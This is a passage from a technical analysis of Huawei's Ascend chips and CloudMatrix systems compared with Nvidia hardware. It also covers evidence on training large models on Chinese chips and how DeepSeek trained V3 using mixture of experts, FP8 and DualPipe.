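| All destinations together | 72 | 1,000 GB/s |
| The rest of its rack | 56 | 780 GB/s |
| All other racks | 16 | 220 GB/s |
| Other pods only | 4 | 56 GB/s |
| One direct neighbour, by the shortest path | 4 | 56 GB/s |

The figure for other pods comes from the rack's total of 1,024 lanes, 16 for each of its 64 chips. Direct connections to six other racks take 128 lanes each, which leaves 256 for the switches between pods. Two chips in the same rack can exceed 56 gigabytes a second by sending data along several paths at once, as long as other chips aren't using those paths.

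On these assumptions, an Ascend chip has less bandwidth to other pods than the 100 gigabytes a second a Blackwell chip has to other racks over its ordinary scale-out network. But the Ascend does much less arithmetic, so it still has nearly four times as much of this long-distance bandwidth per 4-bit operation.

Huawei could settle the matter by publishing the system's bisection bandwidth, which is the rate at which one half can send data to the other half, and its pairwise bandwidth, which is the rate between any two chips. According to Epoch AI, Huawei withholds both figures.

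### Has it shipped?

In July 2026 Huawei apparently presented a smaller version of its Atlas 950 SuperPoD, with 1,024 chips and 1 EFLOPS of 8-bit arithmetic. *Представлен суперкомпьютер Huawei Atlas 950 SuperPoD с 256 ТБ памяти* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, repeats Huawei's claim of 6.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's Rubin rack. That claim fits only the full 8,192-chip system, for which it implies that Nvidia's rack has about 1.2 EFLOPS, more than the 1,024-chip version.

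In September Huawei said that the Ascend 950 SuperPoD was in large-scale commercial use and that customers had deployed more than 1,000 Ascend supernodes (its general term for these systems), according to Global Times' *Huawei unveils Ascend 960 SuperPoD as AI computing demand grows* (2026). A year earlier Xu had reported more than 300 of the 384-chip systems. TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026) reported that Huawei Cloud would start renting out Ascend 950 clusters in China on 30 September and abroad on 30 November.

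These announcements seem to conflict with Xu's statement, also in September, that the large systems based on the 950DT were still in testing. The commercial systems may use the 950PR, which Huawei has been selling since March. None of the announcements describes an installed system with 8,192 chips, so the full-size SuperPoD is still a planned product, due at the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

Huawei has unveiled the successor. It originally planned to connect 15,488 Ascend 960 chips in late 2027. Global Times reports that the new system places the optical components close to the chips, which should reduce the power the links use.

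### Why mixture-of-experts models suit large domains

A mixture-of-experts model sends each token to a few of its many experts, so only a small part of the model processes each token. DeepSeek's R1, which Zuo and colleagues tested, has 671 billion parameters. Most of its layers have 256 experts, and each token uses eight of them.

Each read of an expert's parameters from memory should serve as many tokens as possible. If a single chip held the whole model and served 96 users, it would produce 96 tokens at each step. Each token uses eight of the 256 experts, so each read would serve only three tokens on average. Zuo and colleagues spread the experts over 160 chips serving 96 users each, so a typical expert receives 480 tokens per step. Using a larger group of chips in this way reduces the memory traffic per token, which greatly helps a company whose chips are short of fast memory.

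This requires a lot of communication, because tokens have to travel to their experts and back in every such layer. Huawei argues that its network suits this traffic. According to Epoch AI, the company says 96% of the messages are only two bytes long. With messages that small, the number a chip can send per second matters more than the bandwidth of its links.

The CloudMatrix paper makes this claim look misleading, at least as a description of how much data moves. It lists each token sent to an expert at 7.5 kilobytes and each result that comes back at 14 kilobytes. Even if 96 of every 100 messages had two bytes, the other four, at 7.5 kilobytes each, would still carry more than 99% of the data. The 96% could include the small flags and counters that chips exchange to coordinate, but Huawei hasn't published its reasoning.

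Huawei's broader point has better support. Sending a token to eight experts and back in each of R1's 58 expert layers moves about 10 megabytes. At the decode speed that Zuo and colleagues report, that is around 20 gigabytes a second per chip, or 5% of what the chip's links can carry. The links are therefore mostly idle on average, and the delay in starting and coordinating thousands of separate transfers slows the system.

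Tests of the transfers themselves support this. When Zuo and colleagues increased the number of dies exchanging tokens from 8 to 256, each die's outward transfer rate fell from 71 to 54 gigabytes a second, which is about a quarter of its link speed. They describe this as a software bottleneck. The CloudMatrix was still faster than Nvidia's H800s communicating over a scale-out network. The outward trip took 152 microseconds on the CloudMatrix and 194 on the H800s, and the return trip took 149 and 360.

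### How fast does CloudMatrix run DeepSeek's model?

Zuo and colleagues ran R1 on 256 of the 384 chips, using 96 for prefill and 160 for decode. The table compares their results per chip with the published Nvidia results they chose. SGLang is an open-source program for running language models.

| System | Prefill (tokens/s) | Decode (tokens/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C in CloudMatrix | 5,655 | 1,943 |
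| H100 with SGLang | 6,288 | 2,172 |
| H800, DeepSeek's live service | 4,026 | 1,850 |
| H800, DeepSeek's benchmark | 7,839 | 2,325 |

The 910C reached about 90% of the H100's speed in both prefill and decode, better than the 60% that DeepSeek researchers reportedly found for the chip. The paper's summary gives a higher prefill speed of 6,688 tokens a second, but this is a projection that assumes the system shares work perfectly among its experts. The decode speed also depends on the engineers' assumption that the system, which guesses one extra token at each step, would guess right 70% of the time.

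At that decode speed, each user receives about 20 tokens a second. When Zuo and colleagues required about 67 tokens a second per user, each chip's output fell 72%, to 538 tokens a second. To respond faster, each chip must serve fewer users at once, which undoes part of the gain from grouping tokens.

Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 is a fairer comparison for the CloudMatrix than the H100 or H800, which had to spread the model's experts over a slower network. In June 2025 the SGLang developers reported decode speeds of 7,583 tokens a second per chip on the GB200 NVL72 with 2,000-token prompts, while the 910C reached 2,360 with prompts of about that length. If both systems used all their chips for decode, the CloudMatrix would produce about 1.7 times as many tokens as the Nvidia rack, matching its advantage in computing power, but the rack would produce 2.3 times as many tokens per watt as the CloudMatrix.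 The two teams used different settings, so the close match with the specifications is partly luck.

Measurements from outside Huawei are scarce. The most detailed are in the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute's *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), which describes further training of the 1.6-trillion-parameter DeepSeek-V4-Pro on a CloudMatrix. Before engineers optimised the system, communication took 52.2% of the chips' recorded working time. Traffic to and from the experts took only 7.6%, which the engineers credit to the fast links. Most of the remaining communication time went on combining results from chips that shared a layer or a batch of data, and on passing data between groups of chips that handled successive layers. Some of those groups had more work than others, so chips also sat idle waiting for the slower groups.

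## Have large models been trained on Chinese chips?

A large cluster is useful for training only if its software keeps the chips busy and the system runs for weeks. It is hard to tell from press coverage whether Chinese chips have met this standard, because reports often treat four different claims as one. The weakest claim is that a model trained on other chips runs on Huawei's Ascend chips. A stronger one is that someone used Ascends to fine-tune a finished model, which means continuing its training on a small set of specialised data. The third is that a developer used them for part of pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from trillions of tokens. The strongest is that a developer used them for all of the training.

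Pre-training is the hardest of these because thousands of chips must work in sync for weeks. Even Nvidia's hardware fails often at that scale. Reflection, an American start-up, reports in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) that pre-training its Beam model on 6,144 Nvidia GB300 chips took 21.9 days and was interrupted 103 times. A typical restart took about an hour.

### Running models on Ascend

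Large models clearly run on Huawei's Ascend chips. According to Eastmoney's *国芯训练国模！DeepSeek下一代大模型计划用昇腾芯片训练* (2026), the first large deployment of DeepSeek's models on the chips took place during the Chinese New Year holiday of 2025, after Huawei's leaders told its cloud division on 28 January to support the models quickly.

The best recent evidence comes from DeepSeek, which on 1 December 2026 published the code that runs V4.1 Flash, the successor to the smaller of its V4 models, on Huawei's Ascend 950DT. It also released measurements from that afternoon's peak traffic. HK01's *DeepSeek開源華為昇騰推理代碼 罕見披露國產晶片真實性能及收入* lists them alongside measurements for an unnamed competing chip.

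| | Ascend 950DT | Unnamed competitor |
|---|---|---|
| Median wait for the first token | 277 ms | 205 ms |
| Output speed for one user | 138 tokens/s | 239 tokens/s |
| Revenue per chip per hour, at off-peak prices | 118 yuan | 318 yuan |

DeepSeek applied the same prices to both chips, so the revenue figures mean that an Ascend did about 37% as much paid work as its competitor. HK01 reports that the industry takes the competitor to be Nvidia's B200 or GB200. This fits Global Times' *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*, which lists the code's supported Nvidia chips as "SM100", Nvidia's label for that generation. If the guess is right, the Ascend 950DT has about a fifth of its competitor's 8-bit speed and half its memory bandwidth, and its 37% output falls between those ratios.

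Memory probably mattered more than arithmetic in this test. Prompts averaged 98,000 tokens, but the system had stored results from earlier requests for 97.2% of the input, so the chips had little prefill to do. Lianhe Zaobao's *DeepSeek公开华为晶片推理数据 国产算力商业化提速* notes that DeepSeek did not disclose what either chip costs to buy, power or maintain, so the figures don't show which is cheaper to use. The figures are also evidence that some 950DT systems were serving customers by December, although Xu had expected large-scale supply only around the turn of the year.

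Some articles have misreported developers' claims about running models on Chinese chips as claims about training them. When the Beijing company Zhipu released GLM-5 in February 2026, some articles said the company had trained the model entirely on Ascend chips. Reuters reported only that Zhipu had used Chinese chips, including Ascends, for inference.

### CANN and CUDA

A chip runs a model as a series of kernels, small programs that each do one operation, such as multiplying two matrices. Developers usually write models in PyTorch, a free programming framework, which calls a kernel for each operation. On Nvidia's chips, the kernels rely on CUDA, a platform of programming tools and libraries that Nvidia launched in 2007. Huawei's equivalent is CANN (Compute Architecture for Neural Networks), and engineers write its kernels in the AscendC language.

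CUDA's biggest advantage is the amount of tested code already written for it. Reflection's engineers took their attention kernel and their code for sending tokens to experts from open-source projects. When a kernel for RMSNorm, a step that keeps numbers in a stable range, interfered with communication between chips, they switched to the version in another Nvidia library and cut the time per training step by 10%. In *SLAI T-Rex*, the Shenzhen study of training on Ascend, the engineers rewrote their slow RMSNorm kernel themselves in AscendC, which made it about 7.5 times as fast.

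Writing AscendC also takes more work than writing CUDA. A complete kernel has one part that runs on the Ascend chip and another that runs on the CPU and calculates how to divide the data into blocks. The programmer also has to schedule each block's movement between the chip's several memories, much of which Nvidia's hardware handles automatically. There are fewer public examples of AscendC than of CUDA, so AI coding tools are less capable with it.

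DeepSeek's releases may help other Chinese developers with this. DeepSeek published low-level programming tools for Ascend at the end of September, and in December it released DeepInfer, inference software that works on both Nvidia's chips and the Ascend 950. The Ascend version uses CANN 9.3, according to UDN's *DeepSeek開源華為昇騰生產級推理程式碼 已跑起DeepSeek V4.1*, which adds that a company offering an online service would still need its own cache system and load balancing. DeepInfer is only for inference, while training needs a second set of kernels for the backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter.

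### How engineers measure training efficiency

The usual measure is model FLOPs utilization (MFU), the share of the chips' peak arithmetic capacity used for the model's own calculations. FLOPs are floating-point operations, the additions and multiplications done on fractional numbers.

MFU = (operations per token × tokens trained per second) ÷ (number of chips × peak operations per second per chip)

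Training takes roughly six operations per token for each active parameter, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. Beam has 501 billion parameters but uses only 23.4 billion for any one token, so training on one token takes about 140 billion operations. Reflection says each of its chips has a peak 16-bit speed of 2,250 trillion operations a second. A chip that processes 3,370 training tokens a second does about 472 trillion useful operations a second, or 21% of its peak. Reflection reports the same model FLOPs utilization (MFU) when training runs smoothly. Slow periods after restarts reduced the average to 18%.

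The rest of the peak is lost while chips wait for data or for each other, or repeat calculations to save memory.

### Fine-tuning DeepSeek-V4-Pro on Ascend

In June the Shenzhen government announced that a cluster of 1,000 Ascend 910Cs had post-trained DeepSeek's largest model, V4-Pro (James 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). Post-training is everything developers do to a model after pre-training, including fine-tuning. *SLAI T-Rex*, published in July by the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, appears to describe the same project.

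The engineers trained V4-Pro to turn practical problems, such as scheduling and transport, into mathematical models that optimisation software can solve. They adjusted all 1.6 trillion parameters, whereas methods that need less computing train only a small add-on. V4-Pro's average score on four benchmarks rose from 70.2% to 77.3%. MFU rose from 11.67% with the publicly available training recipe for Ascend to 34.22% by the end of the project, so the same chips were training 2.93 times as fast.

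#### Why communication took so long

Communication took 52.2% of kernel time in the baseline, largely because the chips had too little memory. The engineers treat each of the 910C's two dies as a separate processor with 64 gigabytes. To fit the model, a simple setup has to split each layer among four dies, which must repeatedly combine their partial results. Combining those partial results and exchanging results between groups training on different data took 25.2% of kernel time. Passing results between groups that handle successive layers took another 19.2%, much of it spent waiting for the groups with the most work.

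#### What the engineers changed

To reduce communication, the engineers split the attention layers between two dies instead of four and stopped splitting individual experts. They also divided the model's layers into smaller, interleaved pieces, which shortened the waits between groups. They rejected the schedule DeepSeek devised for V3 because it would have required each die to hold two pieces of the model at once, and the dies were already using up to 54.6 of their 64 gigabytes of memory.

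Before dies can exchange tokens, they still have to wait to find out how many each expert will receive. The engineers had the dies use some of this time to run each layer's shared expert, which can run during the wait because it processes every token.

To free memory, they moved the optimizer's data, which includes a record of past adjustments to each parameter, to the ordinary processors' memory. Each die updates one block of parameters while the next block's data is on its way, so the transfers add little delay.

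Removing all communication would have raised MFU to about 24% at most, so the engineers also merged and rewrote kernels to reduce the time the chips spent idle or computing. PyTorch had broken some operations into chains of tiny kernels, and a profile of one training step showed 206,503 kernel launches. Each kernel in a chain reads its input from the die's main memory and writes its result back. Replacing a chain of six kernels with one made one part of the calculation nearly nine times as fast.

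#### Why sparse attention ran slowly

V4 uses sparse attention, in which each token attends to only some of the earlier ones. This saves arithmetic but makes memory access irregular, which Ascend chips handle poorly. The sparse-attention kernels took about a quarter of the kernel time not spent on communication. In the slowest one, which handles the backward pass, the calculating circuits were busy only 9.5% of the time. The die spent most of the rest working out addresses, collecting scattered data and writing results back. By comparison, its matrix units were busy 85% to 95% of the time during ordinary matrix multiplication.

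Much of the data movement was unnecessary, because neighbouring tokens nearly always used the same earlier blocks of text but the kernel fetched those blocks again for each token. The team built AuraKernel, an AI agent that rewrites kernels and tests them on real chips. AuraKernel changed the kernel to process neighbouring tokens together, which made the kernel up to 1.24 times as fast. The kernel had accounted for 16.9% of computing time, so the change saved only about 3% of the total.

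#### How much the study shows

*SLAI T-Rex* is good evidence that Ascend chips can fine-tune a very large model, but it does not cover pre-training from scratch. In the project's "continued pre-training" stage, the engineers fed more text to a model that DeepSeek had already trained.

The scale was also far smaller than in DeepSeek's own pre-training. To test stability, the engineers trained the smaller V4-Flash for 800 steps on 128 dies, and no step failed. Each step used 128 sequences of up to 8,192 tokens, so the test covered at most 840 million tokens. DeepSeek pre-trained V4-Flash on 32 trillion tokens, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), or about 38,000 times as many.

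The supply of Ascend chips alone would not rule out a full training run on them. DeepSeek pre-trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, and each token uses 49 billion parameters, so the run took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations by the rule used for Beam. At an MFU of 34.22%, 10,000 Ascend 910Cs would need 42 days for that, compared with 123 days at the baseline's 11.67%. Huawei shipped about 800,000 Ascends in 2025, far more than such a cluster would need. But nobody has published evidence that a cluster of that size can sustain a 34% MFU on V4-Pro for six weeks.

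### How do these figures compare with Nvidia's?

MFU is a share of each chip's own peak speed, so a slower chip can have a higher MFU and still do less work. An MFU of 34.22% therefore doesn't necessarily mean more work per chip than Reflection's 21%. The last column of the table shows MFU multiplied by peak 16-bit speed.

| Training run | Chip | MFU | Useful work per chip (trillion operations/s) |
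|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Pro fine-tuning, baseline | Ascend 910C | 11.67% | 91 |
| V4-Pro fine-tuning, optimised | Ascend 910C | 34.22% | 267 |
| Beam pre-training | Nvidia GB300 | 21% | 472 |
| Beam, later training on texts of up to 32,000 tokens | Nvidia GB300 | 13.7% | 308 |
| Beam, later training on texts of up to 512,000 tokens | Nvidia GB300 | 7.7% | 173 |
| DeepSeek-V3 pre-training | Nvidia H800 | 38.9% or 43.7% | 385 or 432 |

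DeepSeek's two figures for V3 describe the same run and come from its 2025 paper on the model's hardware. The higher figure counts the attention calculations between all tokens, while the lower one leaves out those between a token and later ones, which a language model never uses. Reflection omits the core attention calculations, although they would add only about 2% in its pre-training. It warns that MFU figures may differ because of how the calculations are counted.

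The workloads differ too. Reflection's MFU fell by almost two-thirds on the same type of chip when it moved to very long texts. Meta reported 38% to 43% for its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on H100s, but that model doesn't use a mixture of experts, which makes it easier to train efficiently. After the optimisation, the 910C's MFU was within the range that developers report on Nvidia hardware, but a GB300 did about 1.8 times as much useful work as a 910C in ordinary pre-training.

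### Models that developers say they trained wholly on Ascend

Huawei has made the most detailed claim to have trained a large model on Chinese chips. Its May 2025 paper, *Pangu Ultra MoE*, describes a mixture-of-experts model with 718 billion parameters that uses 39 billion of them to process each token. Huawei says it used its own Ascend chips for every stage of training. On about 6,000 chips, it reports a model FLOPs utilization (MFU), the share of the chips' theoretical peak computing speed used to train the model, of 30%, up from 18.9% in an earlier setup. It also says the model performs about as well as DeepSeek's R1.

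Huawei later released the model's parameters, so outsiders can test its quality, but the parameters do not show which chips were used to train it. The claim that it was trained entirely on Ascend chips therefore depends on Huawei's own account, and Huawei has a commercial interest in the claim because it sells those chips.

In July 2025 an anonymous group called HonestAGI argued that Huawei had probably built a smaller model, Pangu Pro MoE, on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, because the two models' parameters were so similar. Huawei denied this. If a company starts from another developer's model, the result depends partly on pre-training done on that developer's chips, even if all the later training takes place on Ascend.

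Other Chinese developers have made similar claims. China Telecom's AI institute says it trained TeleChat3-MoE, a family of models with 105 billion to over a trillion parameters, on Ascends from start to finish, and it described the work in a paper at the end of 2025. In January 2026 Zhipu said it had done the same with GLM-Image, an image generator that is much easier to train because it has only about 16 billion parameters. The speech-technology company iFlytek has said since 2025 that it trains its Spark reasoning models entirely on Chinese computing systems.

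In these claims, "Chinese chips" means chips designed by a Chinese company. TSMC probably made many of the Ascend dies that Huawei used before 2026, so even a model trained entirely on Ascend chips doesn't show that Chinese factories could have supplied the hardware.

### DeepSeek and Ascend, from R2 to V5

DeepSeek struggled to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips, even though it has more experience training frontier models than most Chinese companies. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that Chinese authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to use Ascend chips after it released R1. DeepSeek tried to train R1's successor, R2, on them and ran into persistent technical problems. Huawei sent engineers to DeepSeek's office, but they never completed a successful training run. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and planned to use Ascend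 chips for inference.

According to the Financial Times, the problems were the main reason R2 missed its planned launch in May. Its sources blamed unstable chips, slow links between them, and software worse than Nvidia's. DeepSeek has not published its own account, so it is unclear how much each problem contributed. *SLAI T-Rex* later confirmed that software could leave much of Ascend's speed unused, but its stability test was too short to show how often large Ascend clusters fail.

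Accounts conflict over which chips DeepSeek used to train V4, which it released as a preview on 24 April 2026. Huawei said that DeepSeek had used Huawei chips for some of the training, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek unveils new AI model tailored for Huawei chips*. It didn't say whether this was pre-training or later fine-tuning. Two months earlier, a senior Trump administration official had told Reuters that DeepSeek trained its forthcoming model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which US rules ban from export to China. DeepSeek has acknowledged using Nvidia chips in general, but has not said whether any were subject to export bans.

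Both accounts could be true if DeepSeek did most of the pre-training on Nvidia chips and a smaller part of the work on Ascends. TechNode's later report, *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026), also suggests that Huawei's share was small. It cites STAR Market Daily, a Chinese financial newspaper, as saying that Ascends had mainly handled inference for DeepSeek's models. On the public evidence, V4 runs on Ascend, but the claim that DeepSeek also did part of the training there is unconfirmed.

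V5 could change that. On 3 November 2026 STAR Market Daily reported, citing several industry sources, that DeepSeek plans to train the model on Ascend chips. Eastmoney's republished version specifies pre-training. Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, says the Ascend 950 would be the core training hardware, which does not rule out other chips. None of these reports says that training has begun. Training in 2027 would fit Huawei's schedule for supplying large 950DT systems.

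## How did DeepSeek train V3 on a weakened Nvidia chip?

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800s and described the training in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Six months later, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) explained which decisions were made because of the hardware. Some of the methods were older than V3, but V3 was the first openly released model to combine them at this scale, and later Chinese work on efficient training builds on it.

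For AI work, the H800 is an H100 with slower links to other chips, which carry 400 gigabytes a second instead of 900, counting both directions. Only methods that reduce traffic on those links directly compensate for the export controls. Most of V3's methods address limits that H100 owners also face.

### A large model that uses little of itself

Each layer of a language model has an attention part, where tokens exchange information, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. In a dense model such as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, every token passes through every parameter. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. In 58 of its 61 layers, it replaces the feed-forward part with 256 small networks called routed experts and one shared expert that processes every token.

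When a token reaches one of these layers, the model gives each routed expert a score between 0 and 1 by comparing the token with a vector stored for that expert. It sends the token to the eight highest-scoring experts, weights their results in proportion to their scores, and adds them to the shared expert's result.

This takes little computation because each token uses only a small share of V3's parameters. Each expert consists of three matrices of 7,168 by 2,048 numbers, or 44 million parameters, so all the routed experts together hold about 654 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters. A token uses 8 of every 256 routed experts, or about 20 billion parameters. Adding the 17 billion parameters that every token uses gives the 37 billion active parameters that DeepSeek reports.

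Under the rule of six operations per active parameter, training takes 222 billion operations per token for V3 and 2,430 billion for Llama 3.1 405B. Zhao and colleagues also count the attention between tokens and get 250 billion and 2,448 billion. V3 therefore needs about a tenth of the arithmetic per token. Zhao and colleagues say that mixture-of-experts models such as V3 match or beat dense models with less arithmetic.

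This saves arithmetic, but the chips still have to hold all 671 billion parameters. At one byte each, the parameters fill more than eight H800s, and training needs several times that much memory. The model therefore has to be spread over many chips, and tokens must move between them to reach their experts. Much of DeepSeek's other work on V3 went into keeping this traffic from slowing training.

The controls did not prompt the mixture-of-experts design. Google researchers trained large models with it years before the controls existed, and developers with better chips use it too. Reflection, for example, trained Beam on Nvidia's GB300s. The design suits a company that cannot buy more computing power, provided its chips have enough memory.

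### Keeping the experts equally busy

If nothing constrains the routing, the model tends to send too many tokens to a few experts, and all the chips in a group have to wait for the busiest one. If one chip in a group of 64 receives 50% more tokens than average, the group works at two-thirds of its capacity.

Developers had usually dealt with this by adding a penalty for uneven use, called an auxiliary loss, to the error that training is meant to reduce. But a strong penalty pushes the model to spread its tokens evenly, including when that makes its predictions worse.

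DeepSeek instead gives each expert a bias, a number that it adds to the expert's score only when choosing the eight:

chosen experts = the eight with the highest (score + bias)

After every training step, the program lowers the bias of each overloaded expert by 0.001 and raises that of each underused one by the same amount. Suppose two experts with scores of 0.62 and 0.60 compete for the last of a token's eight expert slots. If the first has been overloaded for 30 steps, its bias has dropped by 0.03, and the token goes to the second. The model still weights the second expert's result by its true score of 0.60, so the bias changes only where the token goes.

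DeepSeek calls this method "auxiliary-loss-free", although V3 keeps a small penalty, with a weight of 0.0001, to prevent extreme imbalance within a single text. DeepSeek tested the method by training two smaller models, with about 16 billion and 229 billion parameters, each once with the older penalty and once with biases. The versions with biases scored better on most benchmarks. Their experts also specialised more clearly by subject, as one would expect if the penalty had been forcing tokens onto unsuitable experts. Each comparison rests on one pair of training runs, so small differences on single benchmarks mean little.

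This method would help on any chip. DeepSeek kept it in V4, with the same step of 0.001. Even with the load balanced across experts, V4's error sometimes jumped during training. DeepSeek traced the jumps to extreme values in the expert layers, which the routing seemed to make worse. *DeepSeek-V4* describes two fixes that worked, but the company says it does not fully understand why.

### Training with 8-bit numbers

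Most developers train with 16-bit numbers, usually in a format called BF16. The H800 does twice as many operations a second with FP8, an 8-bit format, and each number takes half the memory and half the time to send over a link. Nvidia's chips had supported FP8 training for some time, but according to Zhao and colleagues, no large open model before V3 had used it.

The difficulty with FP8 is its low precision. DeepSeek's version has only eight possible values between one power of two and the next, so neighbouring numbers differ by at least 6%. BF16 has 128 values over the same range. A model can tolerate a lot of random rounding, but not in every calculation, so DeepSeek used FP8 only where the saving was largest.

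| Part of the training | Number format |
|---|---|
| Large matrix multiplications, including those in the experts | FP8 |
| Sending tokens to experts | FP8 |
| Returning the experts' results | BF16 |
| Attention between tokens, expert scores, normalisation, first and last layers | BF16 or FP32 |
| Master copy of the parameters | FP32 |

The master copy needs 32 bits because each training step changes a parameter by a tiny fraction. In FP8, a change of 0.1% would disappear in rounding, and the model would stop learning. The program therefore updates the master copy and converts its values to FP8 for multiplication.

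#### Scaling in small groups

FP8 covers numbers from about 0.002 to 448. To fit a set of numbers into that range, the program divides them all by a common factor based on the largest. If a whole matrix shares one factor, a single extreme value can push thousands of ordinary numbers to the bottom of the range, where they lose precision or become zero. DeepSeek used a separate factor for every 128 numbers in the data passing through the model and for every 128-by-128 block of parameters, so that an extreme value affects only its own group.

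#### Adding up without losing the small numbers

A matrix multiplication adds up thousands of products. The H800's matrix circuits keep the running total with only 13 bits after the leading digit. Once a total passes 512, the smallest change those bits can record is one-sixteenth, so smaller products add nothing. When DeepSeek multiplied random matrices with 4,096 products in each sum, errors reached nearly 2%.

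DeepSeek solved this by moving the partial total into 32-bit registers elsewhere on the chip after every 128 products and continuing the sum there. The transfers take some time, but DeepSeek found that they caused little slowdown, because the matrix circuits can do other work in the meantime.

#### What FP8 cost and gained

Before training V3, DeepSeek trained two versions of its previous model, V2, with 16 billion and 230 billion parameters, in both FP8 and BF16. The training error with FP8 stayed within 0.25% of the error with BF16, which DeepSeek says is within the normal random variation between runs. The company did not run this comparison on V3 itself.

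It also did not say how much faster V3 trained with FP8. The speed-up was certainly less than twofold, because the chips spend time on other calculations and on waiting. FP8 makes V3's efficiency look better than it was. The MFU given earlier for V3, 38.9% or 43.7%, is a share of the H800's 16-bit peak. It would be about 20% of the 8-bit peak, which is twice as high. Meta's similar figures for Llama 3 are therefore not directly comparable.

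DeepSeek also invented a logarithmic 8-bit format for traffic between chips. In tests on models with about 7 billion parameters, it was more accurate than FP8. But converting the numbers added 50% to 100% to the communication time, so DeepSeek did not use the format.

FP8 training is useful on any chip that supports it, and the controls had not slowed the H800's arithmetic. Nvidia has since added hardware for scaling numbers in small groups to its Blackwell chips, which removes some of the extra work that DeepSeek's software did on the H800. Huawei's Ascend 910C can calculate with 8-bit integers but not with FP8. The Ascend 950 was the first Ascend chip to support FP8, so engineers could not have repeated V3's method on Chinese chips until 2026.

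### Where the slower links mattered

The Shenzhen engineers combined several ways of dividing a model among Ascend chips. Tensor parallelism splits each layer among several chips, which must repeatedly combine their partial results. Pipeline parallelism gives successive layers to different groups of chips, and expert parallelism puts different experts on different chips.

DeepSeek avoided tensor parallelism when training V3 because the H800's links were too slow for it, and relied on pipeline and expert parallelism instead. This is the clearest case of the export controls changing how DeepSeek trained V3. It used tensor parallelism only in some inference work, where it shortens the wait for each token.

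DeepSeek gave each server of eight H800s eight fast network cards, the same number and speed as in Nvidia's own H100 servers. The cards therefore did not make up for the H800's slower links, although Zhao and colleagues say they did. Nobody has published a training run of V3 on H100s, which would show how much the slower links hindered training.

### At most four machines per token

The H800s in one server exchange data over NVLink, Nvidia's link between chips, which can carry 200 gigabytes a second each way. DeepSeek achieved about 160. Between servers, data travels over InfiniBand, a fast data-centre network, at 50 gigabytes a second per chip. The data sent to and from the model's experts travels over both NVLink and InfiniBand.

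DeepSeek spread the 256 experts of a layer over eight servers, with 32 on each, so a token's eight experts could be on up to eight different servers. To reduce traffic between servers, the program sends only one copy of a token to each server that needs it. A chip there passes the copy over NVLink to every chip that holds one of the token's experts.

DeepSeek then limited each token to four servers. The model adds up the two highest expert scores on each server and picks the four servers with the highest totals. It then chooses the token's eight experts from those four servers.

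If tokens chose their experts at random, a token's eight experts would be spread over 5.3 servers on average. Sending one copy to each server would therefore cut the traffic from eight copies per token to about five. Limiting each token to four servers cuts it to at most four, which saves about another quarter but sometimes denies a token one of its best experts. DeepSeek says it tested how its routing affected accuracy, but it published a figure only for FP8.

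The export controls had little to do with this limit, which reduces traffic on InfiniBand. Nvidia did not slow InfiniBand down for China, so a cluster of H100s with the same network cards would have the same bottleneck. DeepSeek calculated that the weakened NVLink could pass each incoming token to 3.2 experts per server without causing a delay, or about 13 across four servers, which is more than the eight that V3 uses.

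DeepSeek dropped the limit in V4. The company says it redesigned how it divides the model among chips to keep training efficient without the limit, but it doesn't say how much this improved the model.

### DualPipe: computing while data travels

Even with the limit, expert traffic takes about as long as the calculation, and DeepSeek put the ratio at roughly 1:1. Sending a token to four servers and back moves about 86 kilobytes in each expert layer, which takes about 2 microseconds at the 40 gigabytes a second that InfiniBand delivers in practice. The forward calculation for one token takes about 1.4 billion operations per layer, or 1.4 microseconds at the H800's 16-bit peak and 3.6 at the average speed that DeepSeek achieved. A chip that computed and then waited for the data would be idle about half the time.

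DualPipe, DeepSeek's schedule for pipeline parallelism, fills those waits with other work. The training program divides each batch of text into microbatches, which pass through the model one after another, first forwards and then backwards. It splits the forward pass through each layer into four steps: attention, sending tokens to the experts, the experts' calculation, and returning the results. The first and third steps use the arithmetic circuits, and the second and fourth use the links. DualPipe pairs the forward pass of one microbatch with the backward pass of another and staggers them, so that one is computing while the other's data is in transit.

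DualPipe also shortens the idle periods, called bubbles, at the start and end of each training step. In a pipeline, the chips that hold the last layers are idle until the first microbatch reaches them, and the chips that hold the first layers wait at the end of the step for the backward pass. DualPipe feeds microbatches in from both ends of the pipeline at once, so chips start work sooner.

Qi, Wan and colleagues (2025) compared the idle time of several schedules in *DualPipe could be better without the Dual*. In their formulas, d is the number of devices in the pipeline, F is the time for a forward pass through one stage, B is the time for a backward pass, W is the part of B that calculates changes to the parameters, and F&B is the time for overlapping forward and backward passes. The example column gives times in units of F and assumes eight devices, B = 2, W = 0.5 and F&B = 3, so the overlap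 itself saves no time.

| Schedule | Idle time | Example | Copies of the parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1F1B (a standard schedule) | (d − 1)(F + B) | 21 | 1 |
| ZB1P (an improved version) | (d − 1)(F + B − 2W) | 14 | 1 |
| DualPipe | (d/2 − 1)(F&B + B − 3W) | 10.5 | 2 |
| Cut-in-half | ((d − 1)/2)(F&B + B − 3W) | 12.3 | 1 |

If hiding the expert traffic reduced F&B from 3 to 2, DualPipe's idle time in this example would drop to 7.5.

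In measurements on V3's cluster, a training step on about 63 million tokens took 19.9 seconds. The chips ran overlapping forward and backward passes for 14 of those seconds and were idle in pipeline bubbles for another 2.1, about 10% of the step. Most of the rest went on starting and finishing the pipeline. DeepSeek has not published V3's speed under another schedule, so the gain from DualPipe is unknown.

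#### Why DualPipe changed after V3

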